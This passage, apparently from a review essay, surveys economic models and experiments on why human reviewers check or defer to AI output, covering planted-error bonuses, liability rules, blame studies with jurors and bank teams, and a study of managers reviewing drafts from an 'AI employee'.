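The required bonus no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If the insurer plants errors in 2% of claims, a bonus just above \$125 is enough to get the reviewer to check, and the insurer pays about \$2 a claim on average however accurate the AI becomes. Since the reviewer can't tell which claims contain planted errors, she has to check all of them equally carefully.

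The insurer could instead pay her for each real AI error she corrects. The impossibility proof does not rule this out, because the payment depends on what the AI got wrong as well as on her final answer. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bounty of \$2,500 would also average \$2 a claim. But she would have to open about 1,250 files for each payment, and most people would want far more than \$2 a file to accept that risk. Planted errors make the payments smaller and much more regular.

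The scheme works only if the employer knows the right answer to each planted case and the worker can't recognise a planted case without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output to resemble its natural mistakes or reusing real errors that workers corrected in the past. The reused errors are harder to spot, but an employer with a very accurate AI may have few of them. In a hospital or an insurance office, someone would also have to stop a planted error from taking effect if the worker missed it.

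Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations of data labelling, where people correct an AI's labels so that researchers can estimate an average or a statistical relationship. For the same precision, the scheme cost about 80% less than the alternatives on election-survey data and about 70% less on protein data. The simulated workers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so these are the savings to expect if real workers respond the same way.

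The workers in the model know the AI's error rate and the share of planted errors. They also correct every error they find and never spoil a correct output, so none of them faces a doubtful case or fears blame for an override. The bonus might well get a real reviewer to open the file, but her decision to overrule the AI when the evidence is mixed still depends on her override threshold. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which a different incentive scheme reduced over-reliance.

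### Errors in predictable places

The Wharton summary of Bastani and Cachon's work recommends using an AI whose weaknesses are predictable, a remedy that requires no extra pay. Suppose an AI is wrong on 0.1% of claims, but all its errors fall among the 2% that include a handwritten invoice, so its error rate on those claims is 5%. A reviewer who knows this needs a stake of only \$50 to check them, compared with \$2,500 if the errors could be anywhere. She opens 20 of every 1,000 files and still catches 80% of the errors.

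In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to leave a task to the AI as a skill separate from reviewing or repairing its output. He also recommends anything that makes inspection quicker. This helps because, under the checking condition, cutting the cost of a check from \$2 to 20 cents lowers the stake needed for the worker to check as much as a tenfold rise in the error rate would.

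An AI's confidence can indicate where its errors are. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. The best policy they identified lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no benefit beyond that of dividing the cases.

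Many systems fail in places that nobody can predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares such an AI to a bridge whose planks sag more the further apart the supports are. The supports are the questions the AI can answer correctly, and between them it has to guess from the nearest answers it knows. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. When Gans places the supports at random, the average gap a user meets is twice the average gap between supports. An error rate averaged over the AI's strong and weak areas that ignores how often users land in each can therefore make checking look less worthwhile than it is.

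A larger AI has more supports. Doubling their number shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and makes every part of the bridge safer, but the user still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while test scores improve. If the user could see the supports, she could cross only the short spans and would benefit even from an AI that was too unreliable to use blindly.

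The user in Gans's model, unlike the reviewer whose stake stays at \$1,000, defers less to the AI when its errors do more harm. She weighs the benefit of a good answer against a loss that grows with the stakes, and she can decline to use the AI. As the stakes rise, she demands a more reliable AI before she will use it without knowing where it fails. She acts differently from the reviewer because she bears the whole loss herself, and because nobody has shown her the AI's answer and given her fifty files to finish.

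### Handing the whole task to the AI

Some workers can choose whether to use the AI in the first place. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides how often to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. When she delegates, verification is worth the effort if

$$(1-p_a)\,\big[(b_W+\ell_W)\,p_w - C_w\big]\,\phi(s) > C_v(s).$$

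This is the checking condition with a more detailed personal stake, shown in square brackets. The AI's error rate is $1-p_a$. Verification effort $s$ finds an error with probability $\phi(s)$ and lowers the worker's payoff by $C_v(s)$. She gains $b_W$ from a success and loses $\ell_W$ from a failure, but catching an error helps her only if she then gets the task right herself, which happens with probability $p_w$. Redoing the task also lowers her payoff by $C_w$.

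In their illustrative example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. She gets the task right 75% of the time on her own. If the effort of redoing it lowers her payoff by 2.5, it lowers the institution's by only 30% of that amount, so catching an AI error is worth 8 to her and 18.75 to the institution.

The AI in this example is right 65% of the time, so its errors are common. A worker who is bad at spotting them may still delegate every task. Delegating without verifying lowers her chance of success from 75% to 65%, which reduces her average payoff by 1.4. If doing a task herself takes effort worth slightly less than 1.4, she does every task. If it takes slightly more, she delegates every task. A worker who could catch every AI error with little effort would also delegate every task, but would be right 91% of the time.

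Huang and colleagues conclude that an AI can widen the differences between workers even if they all understand it perfectly. Small differences in how well people verify, or in how tiring they find the work, can lead them to completely different habits. An employer who saw a good worker's results suddenly get worse might suspect laziness or blind trust in the AI, even though the worker had responded sensibly to the effort the work required of her.

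### Who has the final say

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) consider whether an organisation should give the final decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices may fit the organisation's aims better, but a person who can't decide anything has little reason to find out which choice is best. An organisation that needs her effort is therefore more likely to leave the decision to her, to invest less in the AI's reliability, or to adopt an AI that may be biased.

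Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes four ways to set up an AI. A "replacement" AI makes the decisions and is good enough to need no human effort. An "unreliable" AI also makes the decisions, but it errs often enough to keep people alert. An "augmentation" AI advises a person who keeps the final say and stays motivated. An "antagonistic" AI also advises a person, but it is designed to produce results she doesn't like, so that she has to work to get a different outcome.

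Athey's example of the last type is a hiring manager who prefers people like himself. An AI trained on his past decisions would recommend the people he already favours, and he could accept its list without reading any applications. An unbiased AI would recommend others, and he would have to read the applications to make a case for his favourites. The company gets more effort out of him, but he may use that effort to defend his bias. If the company lets the AI overrule him, he loses the motivation to read the applications.

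In terms of the checking condition, authority gives a worker a stake in the outcome that doesn't depend on punishment, but only if she cares which decision she makes. The hiring manager does, while the claims reviewer may not care whether a stranger's claim is marked PAY or HOLD. Authority also makes the worker responsible for the decision, and if her employer blames people more for wrong overrides, she may prefer not to use her right to override.

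### When liability makes the operator check

The law can also raise the worker's stake in avoiding errors. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe action and a risky one that may harm someone else. An AI advises her on whether the risky action is likely to go well. Sometimes the AI is unreliable, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. She can pay to verify the advice. If the patient is harmed, her reputation suffers some damage, regardless of who is legally liable.

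If the law makes the doctor liable as the AI's operator, she bears the full harm as well as the damage to her reputation. If the AI's developer is liable, she bears only the damage to her reputation. With a harm of \$10,000, a reputational loss of \$1,000 and the reviewer's figures for checking, she would check above an error rate of about 0.023% if she were liable and above 0.25% if the developer were. (This leaves out what she gives up by abandoning a risky action that would have gone well.)

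De Chiara and colleagues find that making the operator liable gives her the right incentives both to verify the AI and to choose between the actions. But the developer then has no reason to spend money on making the AI more accurate, because operators can't observe that investment. They conclude that operator liability is desirable only where monitoring is critical and liability leads operators to do it. If the AI is accurate enough to do without supervision, developer liability is better because it improves the AI further.

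Developer liability can lead people to use the AI less. A doctor may realise that she will have little reason to check the AI's advice once the developer is liable. If she cares enough about her reputation, she may then avoid the AI, even though the developer would pay for the harm. Improvements in the underlying technology can also lead people to stop supervising the AI when supervision is still worthwhile. If people become better at supervising the AI, it can end up less accurate than it should be.

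De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the doctor has supervised the AI. This gives her a reason to check without relieving the developer of responsibility, and it makes operator liability the best rule in fewer situations. But a court would have to establish whether she verified the advice, which is what the employer in Bastani and Cachon's model can't see.

The expert in this model pays for her own mistakes, but a claims reviewer usually doesn't, because a customer harmed by a wrong decision will sue the insurer. Operator liability then raises $L$, the company's loss, but doesn't change the reviewer's $b$ unless the company passes some of the loss on to her.

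## Experiments on who is blamed when AI-assisted work goes wrong

The models treat the harm a worker suffers from being blamed as a known number. In practice, it depends on how customers, colleagues, managers and juries react to a mistake. Experimenters have measured these reactions by describing or staging a mistake and asking people to divide the responsibility, adjust somebody's pay or reach a verdict. The results conflict on whether working with an AI reduces the blame a person receives. They are more consistent on overrides, at least in medicine, where a doctor who rejects an AI's advice and harms a patient is usually judged more harshly than one who makes the same mistake in agreement with the AI.

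### Sharing responsibility with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people judged a mistake by a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system. Participants learned that an internal investigation had traced the mistake to the team, but not which member had caused it. They then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the teammate's) to 100 (all the employee's). Some imagined being the employee, while others judged somebody else.

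| Mistake | Who the employee was | Employee's share with an AI teammate | Employee's share with a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first study) | Participant | 47.81 | 40.81 | 7.00 |
| Falsified client finances (high harm) | Somebody else | 64.59 | 51.42 | 13.17 |
| Wrong file numbers (low harm) | Somebody else | 64.96 | 53.83 | 11.13 |
| Loans that clients could not repay | Participant | 58.85 | 48.49 | 10.36 |
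| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | Somebody else | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | Participant | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |

In every comparison, people gave the employee more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. (The paper's summary of its studies puts the high-harm difference at 14.17, but the 13.17 in its results fits the average of 12.15 that it reports for the two harm levels.)

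The low-harm mistake made another team work overtime, while the high-harm one left clients with loans they couldn't afford. The difference between 13.17 and 11.13 was not statistically significant, so severity had no clear effect on how people divided the responsibility. But the scale measures shares of responsibility, and 65% of the blame for falsifying a client's finances could be far worse for an employee than 65% of the blame for a filing error. The two mistakes also differ in more than severity, since falsification sounds deliberate.

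Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people think of an AI as working within limits that others set, so they see the human as the one who was free to act differently. Participants did rate the employee as more autonomous when the teammate was an AI, and this statistically accounted for 5.33 of the 12.15 points. But they gave those ratings after dividing the responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. Two other explanations had less support. Participants with an AI teammate did not feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth, and how much of a mind people saw in the AI did not explain their answers.

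Participants still assigned the AI 35 to 52 points of responsibility, compared with 45 to 59 for a human teammate. An employee therefore takes somewhat more of the blame if an AI replaces her colleague. But none of these studies included an employee who worked alone, so they can't show whether she would be blamed more or less without the AI. Participants also didn't know whether the employee had followed the AI or overridden it, and the scale didn't let them blame the vendor or the manager who bought the system.

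Opinions about the AI varied widely. In the high-harm case, the standard deviation of the answers was about 23 points with an AI teammate and 11 with a human one. Most people split the blame between two human colleagues roughly evenly, but had no such convention for an AI. A worker therefore can't infer much about her own manager from the average. The scenarios were imaginary and all set in one bank, and the researchers did not publicly commit to their analyses in advance (preregistration).

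A smaller experiment found an effect in the same direction when the AI was a tool. Magni and Tang (2026), in *The Bot Made Me Do It*, asked 341 business students in Singapore to imagine preparing slides from a spreadsheet made by a colleague called Alex. Half the students received a spreadsheet with misspelled months and faulty calculations. These students held Alex more responsible if Alex had relied on ChatGPT than if a friend had helped (5.20 versus 4.87 on a seven-point scale). Using ChatGPT had no significant direct effect on Alex's performance review. When the work was bad, it lowered the review indirectly, by making Alex seem more responsible, but only by about a tenth of a point on another seven-point scale.

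### When blame costs money

Moving a slider to assign blame has no consequences for the participant. Two experiments instead let participants change someone's pay, and neither found that the human fared worse when an AI was involved.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 participants at a German university solve ten picture puzzles. Each then chose whether to submit their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was either a fellow participant or an algorithm programmed to make as many errors as the people in the room. Another participant earned extra money if an answer drawn at random from the chosen set was correct. This second participant could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, depending on whether the decision-maker had delegated and whether the answer was right.

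On average, people added to the decision-maker's pay even after a failure. In the algorithm group, they added €0.85 when the decision-maker's own answer had failed and €1.30 when the algorithm's had, a statistically significant difference. In the human-delegate group, they added €0.73 when the decision-maker's own answer had failed and €0.83 when the delegate's had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

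The data only weakly support the claim that delegating to an algorithm protects decision-makers more than delegating to a person. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not establish that the groups differ. The algorithm's protection was about 35 cents greater, and the published figures imply that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. There is stronger evidence that decision-makers fared better after an algorithm's failure than after their own.

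*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) found no difference between an AI and a human adviser in a much larger experiment. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Some first read advice, written by either a person or GPT-4, that encouraged one of the choices. Then 633 Americans judged the choices. They could spend their own points, which were worth real money, to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for every one they spent.

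People who chose selfishly without any advice lost an average of 16 points as punishment. Those who had followed advice to be selfish lost only 13, whether the advice came from a person or from the AI, and the data rule out a difference of more than about one point. Those who had ignored advice to be generous lost about 18 points if it came from the AI and 19 if it came from a person, again not a significant difference.

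The evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to the AI. On a scale where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible, they gave human advisers 37.79 and the AI 35.74 when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice. Leib and colleagues call this result exploratory, and the difference did not affect the punishment. They suggest that people may be unwilling to pay to act on so small a difference. The punishment question also drew attention away from the adviser, because evaluators could take points only from the decision-maker.

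The selfish decision-makers knew what they were doing, and the advice gave them an excuse but no new information. A claims reviewer misled by an inaccurate fraud score has a better defence, so following the AI might protect her from blame more than it protected them.

The experiments differ on whether an AI protects people from blame better than another person does. The AI gave less protection in the bank, perhaps more when people delegated puzzles, and about the same when the advice was selfish. The earlier studies that Feier and colleagues review also disagree. Strobel and Kirchkamp found no significant difference in responsibility or guilt between people who shared a decision with a machine and those who shared it with a person, while Shank and co-workers found that people put less blame on humans who monitored an AI than on humans in human-only teams.

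The conflict may come partly from differences in what the person still had to do. The bank employee remained on the team and could presumably have caught the mistake, while the puzzle-solver who delegated had no further part in the outcome. The reviewer signs every decision, so is more like the bank employee.

### Jurors and doctors who overrule the AI

Unlike these experiments, a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested what happens when a professional rejects correct advice from an AI and makes an honest mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

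The radiologist missed the bleeding in every version of the story. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Compared with having no AI, overriding a correct one therefore raised the chance of a verdict against the radiologist by almost 20 percentage points, while having an AI that agreed with the radiologist lowered it by only about six.

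When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect, and that once they learn it isn't, they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. That doesn't obviously explain why they would also forgive a radiologist who agreed with it. Perhaps the error rate made the missed bleed look like a mistake anyone might make.

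People also blamed a radiologist less if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same research group, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it twice.

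The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study, although both readings were wrong. The jurors may have valued the extra effort or the independent first opinion, but the design can't distinguish between these explanations. AJMC (2026), a health-care journal, points out that nobody knows whether a double reading would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed.

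These verdicts give a radiologist different incentives depending on what the AI reports. If the AI flags a bleed and she wrongly overrides it, she has about a 75% chance of losing the lawsuit. If she wrongly follows it, the patient has unnecessary tests and is unlikely to sue. Her legal incentive is therefore to override the flag only when she is nearly certain that the AI is wrong. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, says in the Penn State article, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

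If the AI reports no bleed, the dangerous mistake is to follow it, and half the jurors would find against a radiologist who made that mistake. Fear of a lawsuit should make her more willing to override the AI. Juries like these would push radiologists to accept alarms by default, but would give them much less protection for accepting an all-clear. However, the experiments tested jurors and did not measure how radiologists respond.

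*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines a choice of treatment rather than a missed diagnosis. In its scenarios, a doctor gives a cancer patient either the standard chemotherapy dose or a non-standard one, with or against an AI's recommendation, and the patient comes to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the decision was. The sample included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the verdict to a lay jury.

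| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For a given dose, all three groups rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised ratings by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor chose. The German physicians gave it the most weight when the dose was non-standard, rating the doctor 0.76 points higher.

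Participants judged a doctor who accepted an AI's non-standard advice about as reasonable as one who rejected it, because the AI's support roughly made up for the departure from usual practice. Doctors who rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care went against both the AI and usual practice, and they received the lowest ratings in every group. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would deter doctors from following an AI that recommends unusual treatment, but these results suggest that it would not. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had reported the same pattern among 2,000 US adults.

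The effects were modest, and even the least popular decision scored above the midpoint of the scale. Participants in the medical experiments read a short summary and decided without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. Still, a jury's verdict is enforceable, unlike a colleague's opinion, so these studies come closer than the others to measuring what a worker could lose. They conflict with the survey experiments by Ozer and colleagues, in which the public did not clearly blame a judge more for a mistake made against an algorithm's advice, so the penalty for overriding AI in hospitals may not exist in every job.

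### Whether workers expect the AI to protect them

In the puzzle experiment, Feier and colleagues observed both the punishments and whether decision-makers chose to delegate. Those who could delegate to an algorithm would be treated somewhat more leniently if it failed, but 56.2% of them delegated, not significantly more than the 46.1% of those who could delegate to a person. Decision-makers who thought they had made more errors themselves were more likely to delegate. Decision-makers appear to have been trying to get the right answer, and either didn't foresee the leniency or didn't care about it.

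Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested whether people use algorithms to avoid blame for personnel decisions. They asked 288 people in Germany, mostly young professionals and graduate students, to imagine being an executive who had to predict the future performance of ten software engineers. The predictions would determine either whom the company promoted or whom it dismissed, and participants could delegate the predictions to an algorithm. If people delegate to avoid blame, they should do so more often for dismissals. Participants delegated 25% of the time for dismissals and 21% of the time for promotions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

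Seeing the algorithm's errors had a larger effect. Among participants who watched it make ten practice predictions, 15% delegated, compared with 30% of those who didn't, even though the algorithm was about as accurate as the participants. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that algorithm aversion outweighed blame avoidance. But the engineers were imaginary and nobody was going to hold the participants responsible, so they had little blame to avoid. The experiment shows that an unpleasant task alone did not make people delegate to the algorithm, but it didn't measure whether they thought the algorithm would protect them from blame.

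People may also delegate to feel less guilty, regardless of what others think. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which participants cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. More than 80% cheated when they only had to set the machine a goal, and fewer did when they had to give it explicit rules. Leib and colleagues explain that a vague instruction leaves more room for self-justification. An employee who accepts an AI's prediction might find it similarly easy to see an error as the AI's, but unlike these participants, she isn't trying to gain by cheating.

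Managers who want to share responsibility seem to prefer a human adviser to an algorithm. Leib and colleagues cite a study by Aschauer and co-workers in which experienced managers with that motive chose the human. This fits the bank studies, where more of the responsibility went to a human teammate than to an AI. It conflicts with the idea that workers see an AI as the ideal scapegoat, although employees don't have that choice if their company gives them an AI and no colleague.

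Workers may still underestimate their own share of the responsibility. In the fourth bank study, Nyilasy and colleagues asked some people to imagine being the employee who worked with the AI and others to judge an employee called Jo in the same position. The first group assigned themselves 55.64 points of responsibility, while the second assigned Jo 64.10. Both groups gave their own opinions and didn't predict anyone else's, but a worker who assumed that her manager agreed with her would expect about eight points less responsibility than the manager gave her.

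## Experiments on accountability, pay and careful checking

Employers who want predictions checked more carefully can hold workers accountable for errors or change what they pay them for. Either change should give workers more to gain from opening the file. In experiments, some versions reduced errors, while others only changed who felt responsible or which errors people made. In the largest experiment, researchers instead gave managers an AI "employee" to share responsibility with and measured whether the managers checked less.

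### An AI on the organisation chart

Some companies now give AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart, and 31% said its leaders described AI as an employee or teammate.

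Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with an invented agent called Heath Ledger. It matches invoices to purchase orders, recommends approving, rejecting or holding each one, and schedules payments, but a manager has to sign before any money leaves the company. Her position is much like the claims reviewer's, except that her company describes the AI as a colleague.

That description could make her check less carefully. People expect to answer for mistakes in their own spreadsheets, but a supervisor can blame the subordinate who made a mistake. When the subordinate is an AI, this creates a gap between perceived and enforceable accountability, which Wiles and colleagues call an accountability wedge. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

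To test the idea, they invited the managers back about a week after the survey. Of the 857 who took part, 813 passed an attention check and entered the analysis. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors, which were job descriptions for the HR managers and budgets for the finance managers. Everyone in a field saw the same documents, but Wiles and colleagues randomly varied the story of who had drafted them:

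- an AI tool that the manager had used,
- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart, or
- Alex, a human employee in the same position.

They scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot TP}{2 \cdot TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of errors a manager flagged, $FP$ the number of correct passages she flagged by mistake and $FN$ the number of errors she missed. If the documents contain ten errors and she flags six passages, four of them real errors, her score is 8/16, or 50 points out of 100. The managers were about that good. Those who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's work averaged 48 points and caught 41% of the errors.

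### No average effect, and a large one in some firms

Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the organisation chart.

| Effect of "AI employee" compared with "AI tool" | All managers | No AI agents on the firm's chart | AI agents on the firm's chart |
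|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detection score (points out of 100) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Requests for a further review, when asking had a cost (percentage points) | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility the manager took personally (percentage points) | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI (percentage points) | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

In the firms with AI agents on the chart, managers reviewing an AI tool's drafts scored 44 points, so a drop of 6.9 points is about 16%. The share of managers requesting a further review rose from 50% to 72%, a relative increase of 44%. Managers took 51% of the responsibility themselves when they thought a tool had written the drafts, and about 42% when they thought an AI employee had.

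The average result for error detection is precise enough to rule out an overall fall of more than about four points, so an employer with no AI on its organization chart has little reason to worry that the word "employee" by itself will make managers miss more errors. Some managers may not have taken in what they were told about who drafted the documents, since about a quarter of the AI-tool group could not report it correctly afterwards. That would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

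The result for the firms with AI agents on their charts is weaker evidence, partly because so few managers worked in them. If these managers made up 23% of the final sample, as they did of the survey, only about 60 reviewed each version. The label's effect on scores differed by 8.4 points between the two types of firm, but the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. With a group this small, only large estimates reach statistical significance, so significant estimates are often too large. The difference in requests for further review was clearer, significant at the 1% level. The difference in the shifts in responsibility was significant only at the 10% level, which many researchers would not count as a finding.

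Researchers can also divide a sample in many ways until one division produces a result. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the study's registration, lists error detection and requests for review among its outcomes, but its public part does not mention the organisation-chart split or the question about responsibility, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, says the split was not the main one the researchers had registered. Still, Wiles and colleagues had a reason to choose it, since managers are more likely to take an AI employee seriously if their own company does. They also tried splitting the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of those splits produced the same pattern.

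Wiles and colleagues also didn't choose at random which companies put AI on their charts. Those companies were more often very large, and their managers were more junior and more likely to say that their own boss encouraged AI use. Managers there scored a little lower even when they thought a tool had written the drafts. Something else about these workplaces could have made their managers react to ALEX-3 as they did, so the experiment can't show that removing an AI from the chart would improve checking.

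Besides the label, the stories differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the AI-tool group had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers checked Alex's drafts no less carefully than the tool's.

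### Less responsibility and less checking

Wiles and colleagues suspect that managers check an AI employee's work less because they feel less responsible for it. Calling the AI an employee did not significantly change how confident managers were in signing off on the documents, which makes greater trust in the AI a less likely explanation. In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles described the managers' attitude as "it's already not my job."

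Their data on company size complicate this explanation. In firms with up to 1,000 employees, the AI-employee label shifted 5.5 points of responsibility onto the AI. This result was statistically clearer than the one for firms with AI on the chart. Managers in these smaller firms also took about 5.8 points less responsibility themselves, though that estimate was less certain. Yet their error-detection scores and requests for further review hardly changed. Apparently, people can assign an AI more responsibility and still check its work just as well.

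The shift also seems to conflict with the bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which an employee received more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. Part of the conflict arises because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while the 9-point fall among Wiles's managers is relative to an AI tool. On average, Wiles's managers took about two points more responsibility when the subordinate was ALEX-3 than when it was the human Alex. That is the same direction as in the bank, though a difference so small could easily be chance. In the firms with AI on the chart, however, managers took about six points less responsibility for ALEX-3's drafts than for Alex's, which still conflicts with the bank result.

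### Whether a second review makes up for a worse first one

Asking for another review seems to be a way to shift responsibility, and later versions of the paper call it a "hot potato" effect. Heil quotes the researchers' suggestion that a second review "may reduce the manager's residual blame for errors". In the override condition, it would lower $F$, the blame for following a wrong output, even if the manager found nothing wrong with that output.

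Asking for a further review could also have been good judgement. Almost every manager asked for one when it was free, so Wiles and colleagues used a second question with reward tickets at stake. A manager who asked for a review won three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. The average manager had caught about 41%, so asking was often the winning choice, but most managers in the AI-tool group did not ask.

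In the firms with AI on the chart, the ALEX-3 label made managers better at deciding whether to ask for help. Their requests matched their performance about half the time when they thought a tool had written the drafts, and about two-thirds of the time when they thought ALEX-3 had. Managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts had found fewer errors, so they were right to ask for help. Since the tickets gave them a reason to ask that had nothing to do with blame, the experiment can't distinguish shifting responsibility from honestly admitting that the first review was poor.

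Whether the company ends up with worse documents depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment did not include. Suppose this reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, the same share that managers in these firms caught when reviewing a tool's drafts. Suppose also that managers ask for help equally often regardless of how many errors they have missed.

| | Manager catches | Manager asks for a second review | Caught in total |
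|---|---|---|---|
| Told an AI tool wrote it | 37% | 50% | 49% |
| Told an AI employee wrote it | 30% | 72% | 49% |

On these assumptions the documents are equally good, but the company pays for 22 more second reviews in every hundred. If the second reviewer also checks less carefully on hearing that an AI employee wrote the draft, and catches only 30%, the total falls to 45%, and the label would leave the company paying more for worse documents.

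### How the result changed on its way to the press

These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked "preliminary", which was followed by at least two later versions. HCAMag describes a July version in which the label barely mattered for most managers but reduced error detection by about 16% in firms with AI on the chart. By November the paper had a new subtitle, "Evidence on Delegation and Accountability". According to Heil, the average effect on error detection in that version is still not significant, and the reduction among managers in firms with AI on the chart is 17%.

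Some summaries omit the average result. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a short account of a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the research team, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when their firm's AI was "framed as an employee". Because it cites a study of more than 1,200 managers, a reader would assume that the effect held for all of them. The figure comes from perhaps 120 managers, those in firms with AI on the organisation chart who reviewed either ALEX-3's drafts or the tool's. Fortune (2026) likewise introduced the research by saying that putting AI agents on organisation charts was making human employees "worse at their jobs". Other accounts were more careful. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, written for an MIT research initiative, reports that the differences between the full groups were statistically insignificant before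 discussing the firms where they were significant.

In the March draft, managers' scores were on average practically identical for Alex's work and the tool's, which contradicts several accounts that say managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had written the drafts. Managers in firms with AI on the chart scored about 5 points higher on Alex's drafts than on the tool's and asked for a further review about 14 points less often, but these estimates come from the same small group.

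### Paying people to decide for themselves

None of the managers stood to lose anything at work if they missed an error. An employer could give workers a more direct reason to think by paying them extra for reaching the right answer without the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* tests such a bonus with 180 people. It begins with a model of why workers would follow the AI too often without one.

In the model, a worker can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself. She gains $\gamma$ if the final answer is right and loses $\beta$ if it is wrong, and solving it herself takes effort worth $\lambda$. If $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the worker are right, she accepts the AI's answer whenever

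$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

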